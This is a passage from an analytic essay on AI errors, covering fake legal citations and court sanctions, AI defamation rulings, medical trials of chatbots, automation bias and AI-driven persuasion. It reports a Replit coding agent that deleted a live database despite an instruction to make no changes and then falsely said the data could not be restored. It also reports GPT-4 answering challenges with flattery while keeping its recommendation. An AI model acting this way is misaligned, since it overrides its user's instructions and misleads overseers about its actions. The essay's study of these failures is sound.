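| All (counted in July 2026) | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 |
| Involving a lawyer (counted in October 2026) | 4 | 14 | 207 | 361 |

People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US entries in October and lawyers for 587, or about four in ten. Self-represented people are also the majority worldwide, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). They often can't afford the commercial databases that lawyers use to look up cases, so they are less likely to spot a fake.

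Specialised legal products also hallucinate. Most of the lawyers' entries do not identify the tool, but of the 117 that do, roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### From a count to a rate

Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts, because there are not many cases "all things considered". He has built an automated citation checker, so he would have more to gain from saying the opposite.

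Comparing the database with the federal caseload shows what he means. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that US federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. About two-thirds of the US decisions in the database come from federal courts, which implies roughly 360 for 2025. That is about one for every 1,800 pending cases. The comparison is crude because some of the 360 decisions were not in civil cases and many pending cases began years earlier.

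That ratio is not the error rate of AI-assisted work, because many cases involve no AI and judges do not write about every fake citation. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone used AI to draft a filing in 20% of the pending cases, or 126,600. The estimated share of those cases with a fake citation would then depend on what fraction of fake citations judges mention in their decisions.

| Affected cases that a judge writes about | Affected cases | Share of AI-assisted cases |
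|---|---|---|
| All | 360 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 3,600 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 36,000 | 28% |

The same count is consistent with an error rate of 0.3% or 28%, and the database doesn't show which is closer. Detection also depends on the opposing party. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, found that tainted filings more often come from the plaintiff. Plaintiffs may be more careless, or they may more often face a company whose lawyers have time to check every citation.

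A controlled test can count fake citations that might go undetected in court filings. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, each of which had been the free default at some point, and looked up all of the more than 8,000 citations. The share that were fake fell from about 25% in the earliest versions to 1.23% in the best version, from mid-2024, but rose again to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The documents averaged about 11 citations, so at GPT-5.1's rate about half of such drafts would contain at least one fake if the errors were independent. The researchers modelled their prompts on filings that courts had already flagged, so ordinary drafts may do better. But they counted a citation as fake only if the case did not exist or had a different name, so their figures leave out real cases cited for something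 the court never decided.

Between 2023 and 2025, recorded US cases rose from 11 to 524 a year, while the rate of fake citations from free ChatGPT fell from about 25% to under 7%, so worsening models can't have caused the rise. More people were using AI to write filings, newer models put more citations in each document, and judges had learned to look for fake ones. Charlotin also began collecting cases only in spring 2025, so he probably missed more of the older ones.

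Charlotin's count of decisions began to fall in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. He largely credits better models and tools. Liu and colleagues had argued in June that the problem was not correcting itself. Both could be right about their own period, since the newest model Liu and colleagues tested was from 2025 and a decision often comes months after the filing.

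Some of the fall may disappear as older decisions are added, because the third-quarter figure will probably keep rising. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but by the end of that period it held only 117 fourth-quarter decisions in total, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. Even a real fall in the count would not prove that filings had become more accurate. Misdescriptions of real cases are harder to detect than invented cases, because someone has to read the case and not just look it up.

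The database also cannot show whether AI does worse than people, because it contains no filings written without AI. It is still fairly clear that AI invents cases more often than people do. Liu and colleagues found an example from 2009 but describe such fabrications as rare before language models. People make other mistakes with citations. When the researchers ran an AI checker over appellate briefs written before 2022, it found more than ten typing errors that the human authors had missed. For scientific papers, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses a better design that nobody has yet applied to court filings. It treats the rate of untraceable references before language models as ordinary error, and attributes only the later excess to hallucination.

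### Where the checking failed

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury case in New York, lawyers filed a brief in 2023 citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and filed what they presented as copies, which ChatGPT had also written. They had checked the tool's output against more of its output, which could not show whether the decisions were real.

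Judge P. Kevin Castel attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling as an example, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, both loaded its full text anyway, with links to further fake cases. A careful lawyer would have used these databases to check whether the decision was real. Both fixed the error within days.

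Such mistakes have continued despite three years of publicity. In autumn 2026 a senior prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes its report. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October, but it covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases.

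Invented sources have also appeared in government work. In 2025 the Australian government published a review of its automated penalties for jobseekers, written by the consultancy Deloitte under a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. The review cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte and the officials who accepted the review missed these errors, but Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the field, caught them. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed in it that its staff had used a language model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations still stood. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes similar problems at another large consultancy.

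New York City's chatbot for business owners confidently misstated the law. When reporters from The Markup, a news site, tested it in March 2024, it said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The chatbot was on an official website, and no official checked its answers before business owners read them. The city responded with stronger warnings but left the chatbot running. Misstated rules are harder to catch than invented cases, which a reader can look up and fail to find, because people who ask about a rule usually don't know the law.

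An AI agent can do damage even when nobody believes anything false. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, though he later did. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

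Lemkin's instruction failed because it was only text in the model's input, and the software still gave the agent permission to delete. A confirmation step or a locked database would have stopped the deletion whatever the model produced. The agent's false statement about recovery could also have done lasting harm if Lemkin had believed it and given up.

### Sanctions on the people who relied on AI

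Courts have held the person who signed a filing responsible for it. Judge Castel made the two lawyers in *Mata* and their firm pay $5,000 and send letters to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. According to Vaquill, the largest amount in a US case involving a lawyer is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Such figures can include the other side's legal fees. Large amounts are unusual. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 record a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. Some of the rest are only warnings.

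Judges have punished evasion more than the original mistake. In an Oregon case, the side that had cited fake cases deleted them but kept the statements of law they had supported, and the court called this a cover-up. A federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. In June 2026 another appeals court suspended two lawyers from practice before it for six months. Using a reputable product is not a defence. In a case where counsel had used Westlaw's AI assistant, the court said that even tools from trusted companies carry a risk of errors.

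Larger fines might deter lawyers, but they would have much less effect on people who represent themselves and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

In one English case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The police removed the officer from frontline duty, according to Bot Mutiny. No one reported a hallucination, and a more accurate model would not have helped, because the officer had asked for a statement that would sway the judge.

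### When the provider is liable

A lawyer who files a chatbot's fake citation chose to use the chatbot, but a person it defames may never have used it. In defamation cases, the courts therefore have to decide whether the company that runs the chatbot is responsible.

The clearest ruling against a provider is LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May by a regional court in Munich. In January, two related publishing companies found that a Google search for one of their names plus the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "yes". Google's own search box had suggested the word. The overview accused the business of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and associated it with firms it had no connection to. The first source cited didn't mention the publishers.

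Their lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had still produced similar text.

German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to other people's falsehoods, liable only once it learns of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead held Google directly responsible as the source of the statement in its AI overview, because the overview used its own words and structure, made claims found on none of the linked pages, and was written by a system only Google controlled. Ordinary search engines have lighter duties because the internet would be unusable without them, but people can navigate it without AI summaries.

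Google argued that users know they must check AI answers against the links. The court replied that the overview was complete in itself and carried no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link. The judges also noted that if Google weren't liable, the publishers couldn't sue the linked websites instead, because those websites had never made the accusation.

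The court's most practical point is that Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery did this with a language model, so it is realistic, but it would miss a false accusation that the overview repeated accurately from those pages.

The ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance. It forbids Google from repeating most of the accusations, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awards no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). German courts do not yet agree that AI summaries are the search company's own statements. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees them converging on this view and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court declined to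 adopt it because users understand the summaries as digests of other websites. The law firm Grünecker points out in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that the Berlin claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings may not strictly conflict. Still, the courts disagreed about what an ordinary reader takes an AI summary to be. An appeal in the Hamm case may bring the question before Germany's highest civil court.

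Claimants in the United States face a harder test. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a case where ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled this way partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. The Munich court rejected a similar argument. Public figures in the United States must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This rule suits newspapers, whose editors read a story before printing it, better than AI companies, where nobody reads an answer before the user does.

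The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements generated by its AI tools, and in July 2026 Google lost its bid to have the case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses an unusual theory in the suit, which would use a chatbot's statements about its maker to help prove malice. Such statements are weak evidence, because a chatbot can invent claims about Google as easily as about Starbuck. A record of complaints that Google received and did not act on, like the one in Munich, would be better proof of what the company knew.

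## Trials with users in medicine and other work

Trials with users can show how often people act on a chatbot's wrong answers and whether they would have done better without it, which audits and court records don't. Researchers give an AI tool to some people but not to others, usually at random, and compare how well the two groups do the same work. Many of the best trials are in medicine. Their results are discouraging for people who consult a chatbot on their own and more encouraging for clinicians whose notes an AI checks, although they haven't shown that those clinicians' patients recover any better.

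### People consulting a chatbot from home

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial led from the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had led to their choice.

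Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. Between August and October 2024, each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

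| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

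People who used a chatbot chose the best action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming at least one relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhat under half of its answers included one.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but they did so in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left little room for a broader answer.

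The larger loss came afterwards, when participants left out the right suggestion in at least half of the conversations that contained one. They had little to guide them, since the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. The scoring accounts for some of this loss, because an answer got credit if it included at least one relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 on average, fewer than the models suggested. Still, asking better questions would fix only the smaller of the two problems. A model would also have to make clear which of its suggestions mattered most.

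The models made some of the mistakes themselves. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room, which could have been fatal. The researchers call this an extreme case, so it doesn't show how often chatbots mishandle emergencies. But it is an example of the same sensitivity to wording that Rabanser and colleagues measured in agents.

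Standard tests would not have predicted these results. The researchers also gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, covering the same medical conditions as the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. This is a reason for caution about tests like HalluHard, in which a language model also plays the user.

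The participants were paid £2.25 to act from a script. Someone who is really ill knows more about their symptoms than a script contains and has more reason to describe them fully, but may also be frightened or confused. It is also not quite fair to compare the participants with models that received a doctor's tidy description of the case. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, because both groups read the same scripts.

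### An AI that checks clinicians' notes

Penda Health is a network of clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its record software to advise the officers, who still make every decision. As an officer fills in the notes, GPT-4o reads them in the background and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer may open, and red shows a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

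*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The researchers also report one fewer diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 13.9. Together these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 55% to 48%, so most errors remained.

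Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The physicians judged care from the officers' notes, so a question that an officer asked but did not write down would look like an error. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, which could reduce these apparent errors without any change in care. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, where this is most likely to happen. When Penda staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

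A trial at Penda then used patients' recovery as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The difference was not statistically significant.

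NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the same result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between clinics and officers, and it means the AI group had 0.77 times the control group's odds of failure. Some adjustment was necessary because the groups were spread unevenly, with one clinic having 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. But plausible values range from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial is consistent with a substantial benefit or a slight harm. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more.

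The notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. But they were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever, or at diagnosing high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in children. This fits the suspicion that the tool improves officers' notes more than their care, although some of these subgroups were small. The AI cost four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it seems to have saved on antibiotics.

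Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings. They rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed only 19.5% of the warnings and partly followed 57.3%. The experts judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Officers at Penda often disregarded good advice, so over-reliance was evidently not the main problem there.

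Trials on written cases have had mixed results too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. Like the Oxford participants, doctors given the model did not do as well as the model alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and suggests that doctors may benefit more when they are also trained to use AI.

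### Tools that write and summarise medical records

Hospitals already use AI to summarise records on a large scale. According to Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a white paper that argues for independent evaluation, clinicians use one summarising feature from Epic, a US supplier of medical-record software, more than 16 million times a month.

In August 2026 Bodanki and colleagues posted an evaluation of one of Epic's tools in a group of seven hospitals. They split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual statements, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated, or about seven in an average summary of 60 statements. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports this main finding in its headline, but the 12% is a share of statements, not of time or patients.

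The detector also makes mistakes. It disagreed with physicians on nine of 295 statements from five summaries, an agreement rate of 96.95%. If the same share of all the statements were false alarms, the true rate would be about 9% instead of 12%, and if they were all missed errors, about 15%. Five summaries are too few to show how the detector performs on unusual records. The 12% figure doesn't separate serious errors, such as a wrong drug dose, from harmless ones.

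The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, though a good summary might need only a few notes because medical notes repeat one another a great deal. The tool's inconsistency is harder to defend. When it summarized the same record twice, the summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of cases, so a doctor who opens the summary twice in one day may read different facts about the same patient.

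Discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital, look safer in a study reported by Epocrates, a medical reference service. Physicians used AI-written text in their final note for 57% of 384 discharges. They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries, rating 88% as having no potential for harm and 1% as likely to cause moderate harm. Missing information was the most common fault (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%), and invented content was rare (2%). This 2% can't be compared with the detector's 12%, because physicians using the tool at work report only the errors they notice, whereas the detector checked every statement.

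In a pilot at NYU Langone Health, junior doctors seem to have missed errors in AI-written summaries. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that they edited a smaller share of these summaries than of those written by physicians. The senior doctors who then reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the ones that had begun as AI drafts, so the lower editing rate did not mean that the AI drafts were better.

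Omissions are a problem for AI note-taking as well. In a Yale study described in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, first-year medical students revised their own notes using AI drafts and generally maintained their quality. But the drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A reviewer can check a false statement against the record, but nothing in the draft points to a missing detail, so only someone who was in the room or reads the whole record is likely to notice it.

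In surveys, clinicians like these tools more than they trust them. At the seven hospitals, 97.8% of the clinicians surveyed found Epic's tool easy to use, 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. The last figure seems high to me for a tool with about seven flagged statements in every summary, though Yesil Science takes it as a sign of deep scepticism. At Penda, all the officers who answered a survey said AI Consult had improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial.

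Asking people whether they trust AI doesn't show how they use it. According to Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, a review by O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey found that researchers often don't distinguish between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and using it in a decision. A busy doctor can suspect that a summary is wrong but use it without checking. To measure this, researchers need an experiment in which they know which answers are wrong.

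### Accepting wrong answers

Marcus includes "cognitive surrender" in his list of AI's harms. Shaw and Nave (2026), two researchers at the Wharton School, report a finding by that name in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using it to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation in both cases.

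In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

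The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the same tempting answer anyway. A better estimate comes from assuming that when people did not consult the chatbot on a puzzle, they did as well as the group without one. Under that assumption, people who did consult it solved about 92% of puzzles when it was right and 19% when it was wrong, compared with 46% for the group without a chatbot. By this estimate, wrong answers from the chatbot made people fail more than half of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

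Participants with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time still solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without it. By the same arithmetic, the chatbot would have helped on average until it was wrong about 64% of the time. Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But they chose puzzles that most people get wrong. An expert who is nearly always right could gain much less accuracy from such help and lose much more.

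Two further experiments changed the conditions. In one, a 30-second limit made people less accurate whether or not the chatbot was right. In the other, people received 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance in a lottery, and were told immediately whether they were right. These changes raised the share of wrong AI answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, a large improvement, though they still accepted most of the wrong answers. Few jobs provide such quick feedback, and a doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

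Experts can also be misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which researchers gave doctors either error-free AI advice or advice containing deliberate mistakes. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% of them chose to consult GPT-4o on the six written cases, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

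This trial shows that the quality of advice matters even to trained doctors, but it doesn't show that bad advice is worse than none. The comparison group received correct advice, so doctors who spotted and ignored every planted mistake could still have scored lower because they lacked the correct suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study that compared the decisions of 223 health professionals with and without AI support. Correct support made an accurate decision much more likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The review also reports that having the AI explain its advice does not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

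Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
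|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At Penda, by contrast, officers often disregarded good advice. One likely reason is that the AI's advice came after an officer had examined the patient and formed a view, so accepting it meant changing that view. The radiologists and the puzzle solvers could see or request an answer before forming their own, and accepting it saved effort. None of these studies varied only when the advice appeared, so this explanation remains a guess, but designers of such tools could easily test it.

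Questioning the AI about its answer is a poor way to check it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 staff at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When they challenged its recommendation, its replies first added statistics in support of the original conclusion. After further challenges, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, and then a wider range of arguments, but the recommendation stayed the same. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

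Downes, a commentator on online learning, objects that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the task may have had no correct answer. If it had none, the model was not necessarily wrong to defend its recommendation. Walsh also gives no figure for how often the consultants gave in. The study is therefore better evidence about what GPT-4 wrote than about how much harm it did. Its practical lesson, that a model's output has to be checked outside the conversation, still holds and is the same as that of *Mata v. Avianca*.

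### The arithmetic of human review

Companies often respond to concerns about errors by promising that a person will review the output. The share of outputs still wrong after review is $e \cdot m$, where $e$ is the AI's error rate and $m$ is the share of errors the reviewer misses.

Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers miss 40% of its errors. Then 2.0% of the output is still wrong after review. If a better model is wrong only 2% of the time, but reviewers trust it more and miss 80% of its errors, 1.6% is still wrong after review. The better model makes 60% fewer errors, but the number that reach a patient or client falls by only 20%.

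| AI's error rate | Share of errors missed | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 100% | 2.0% |

Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors when a model improves, even if they work just as hard. For example, if 100 outputs from the old model include three with obvious errors and two with subtle ones, reviewers who catch only the obvious errors miss 40% of the total. If a new model makes only the two subtle errors, the same reviewers miss all of them. The error rate after review is 2% with either model, so the improvement only saves the reviewers some work.

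Inattentive review can cancel most of the gain from a better model, but there is a limit. Once the new model's error rate without review is lower than the old model's error rate after review (below 2% in this example), the new system makes fewer errors even if nobody checks its output.

Reviewers also sometimes change correct output into something wrong. If $w$ is the share of correct outputs that they spoil, the error rate after review is

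$e \cdot m + (1 - e) \cdot w$

Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time and its reviewers miss 80% of its errors. Review then removes 0.4 errors per 100 outputs. If the reviewers also introduce errors into 1% of the correct outputs, they add nearly one error per 100, and the final error rate is about 2.6%, higher than without review. As an AI becomes more accurate, its reviewers must be more careful for review to reduce errors.

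The experiments suggest that 40% is an optimistic figure for missed errors. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists and the puzzle solvers who consulted the chatbot answered wrongly about 80% of the time, and the most experienced radiologists about 55% of the time. Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway. But the AI in these studies was wrong on between a quarter and a half of the items, and people may check even less when errors are rare. None of these studies varied the AI's error rate, so the rise from 40% to 80% is a plausible but untested assumption.

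An employer could measure what share of errors its own staff catch by planting known errors in their work. This would also supply some of the feedback that helped the puzzle solvers. However, double-checking can use up the hours that the tool was supposed to save, as Axios points out, so an employer who counts those hours as savings is assuming that nobody will check very carefully.

### Trials of models that companies have since replaced

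Trials can show things that benchmarks cannot, such as whether people describe their symptoms fully, recognise the right suggestion or change a treatment because of a warning, but they are slow. The Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024, and its results appeared 16 months later. The randomised trial in Kenya finished in July 2025 and was published in June 2026. Both studies tested GPT-4o, as did the puzzle experiments and the trial in Pakistan. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model before any of these results appeared in a journal.

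Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for a particular time and expect newer models to do better. Bean and colleagues are less sure that better models will mean better results for users, since the models they tested already had enough medical knowledge and the problems arose in the conversations with users. I think Bean and colleagues are right to separate the two. Newer models probably no longer make GPT-4o's medical mistakes, but people won't have stopped leaving out symptoms in two years. A model could compensate by asking for what is missing. Researchers could cheaply test whether current models do this by sending them the Oxford participants' opening messages, but only a new trial would show whether people then act on the advice.

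Trials are slowest for the outcomes that matter most. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 patients. At that trial's recruitment rate, this would take more than three years, during which companies would replace the model several times. A trial that long would have to test the whole service and allow the model inside it to change. AI Consult would allow this because Penda designed it to work with any general-purpose model.

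## Evidence on persuasion, elections and public debate

A mistake in one patient's notes can do serious harm, but a falsehood damages public debate only if it reaches many people and changes what they believe, whom they trust or whether they speak up. Since Marcus warned about the 2024 US election, researchers have found in large experiments that chatbots are very persuasive when people discuss politics with them. Researchers have also studied several elections and found little sign that AI changed the results.

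### Cheap falsehood and coordinated personas

A language model can write false posts in bulk for almost nothing, each in a different voice. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of "swarms" of AI agents that pose as ordinary people online. Marcus is one of the article's 22 authors.

In the article's 2025 preprint, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm by five features. Its agents keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same text on fixed schedules, so software could detect them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Agents that each write their own posts at their own times are much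 harder to detect this way.

The main danger Schroeder and colleagues describe is a false consensus. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it, which is sensible when those others made up their minds independently. A thousand accounts controlled by one operator look like a thousand opinions but carry no more information than a single account. Schroeder and colleagues also warn of harassment that drives journalists and politicians out of public life, and of efforts to spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until postponing a vote seems acceptable.

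They present these harms as conditional, and there is still little evidence of complete swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), an October paper that examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched". But some of these capabilities already exist. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

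### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Once people know that AI can fabricate a convincing photograph or recording, someone caught on a real one can claim it is fake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". It can arise without any AI-generated content, as long as the public has heard that such content exists.

During the 2024 US campaign, a viral claim held that photographs of a crowd near Kamala Harris's plane must be fake because the side of the plane did not reflect the people. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd, that thousands of people had been there, and that journalists had taken their own pictures.

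That claim was easy to rebut because the event was public. A similar claim about a recording of two people in a private room could be harder to rebut, because there might be no other witness. Warnings about AI fakes also have a drawback, since they give people a reason to doubt genuine evidence. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators of fake accounts may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake become suspicious of the real ones too.

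The Harris case doesn't show how often the tactic succeeds. Politicians denied true reports long before AI, so the liar's dividend is only the extra credibility such denials have because people now know about AI fakes.

### The case that the fear is overstated

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that concerns about generative AI's effect on misinformation were "overblown", because demand and attention limit the spread of falsehood more than supply does. The internet already contains more false stories than anyone could read, so making them easier to produce does not give any of them more readers.

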